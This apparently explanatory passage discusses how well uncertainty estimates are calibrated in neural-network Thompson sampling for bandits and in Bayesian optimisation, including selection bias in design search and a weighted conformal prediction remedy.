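Shuttle is a classification dataset in which most options give no reward for many rounds. Tan and colleagues say that their variance estimate can be poorly calibrated in such cases. If every reward so far is zero, the network's predictions may barely change, so the estimated variance is close to zero. With a uniform prior on the chance of a reward, five tries without one would still leave a 95% upper bound of 39%. Tan and colleagues suggest setting a minimum variance or adding artificial observations.

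Sampling from the network's distribution for the next reward, instead of the average reward, performed substantially worse. That distribution also includes the aleatoric uncertainty in single rewards. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a system that samples them will choose B over A in 47% of rounds even after it has learned both averages exactly. Ignoring uncertainty and always choosing the highest estimate was sometimes competitive but did worse on harder tasks.

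The paper's theorem gives only limited reassurance. It limits the loss to that of exact Thompson sampling plus a penalty for errors in the probabilities of choosing each option, and an error counts again in every later round. Over 10,000 rounds, a constant error of 0.01 percentage points allows a loss half as large as the theorem's limit for always choosing badly. The theorem also averages over problems drawn from the network's own prior, so it doesn't cover a wrong prior. Researchers could isolate the effect of interval width by multiplying the estimated variances by fixed factors and measuring the losses again.

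### Searching far from the data

Bayesian optimisation fits a model to the designs tested so far, such as candidate drugs, and uses it to choose the next ones. The search favours designs with exceptionally high estimates, and many of these estimates are high only because of error. Suppose 100 designs are equally good and an analyst with a flat prior has a correct 95% interval for each. The interval for the design with the highest estimate contains the true value only 8% of the time. A correct prior would remove this problem, so a search depends heavily on having one.

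Stanton and colleagues measured coverage on two artificial problems with 20 inputs, starting from data in one corner of the input space. Ordinary credible sets had reasonable coverage on randomly held-out data, but their coverage varied widely on the designs that the search chose, so a check on held-out data would have missed the problem.

The remedy adapts conformal prediction by giving more weight to tested designs that resemble those the search would choose. When a new design is too far from the data, its weight exceeds the permitted error rate, and the conformal set has to include every possible outcome. The method therefore steers the search towards designs where it can still make useful predictions. Coverage for the chosen designs stayed close to its target, although the formal guarantee does not apply to data that the search selected.

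On these problems, the better coverage did not make the search noticeably faster or slower. A search ranks designs, and the ranking does not change if every estimate is too high by the same amount. The same error does change which actions a guardrail allows, because a guardrail compares each estimate with a fixed threshold.
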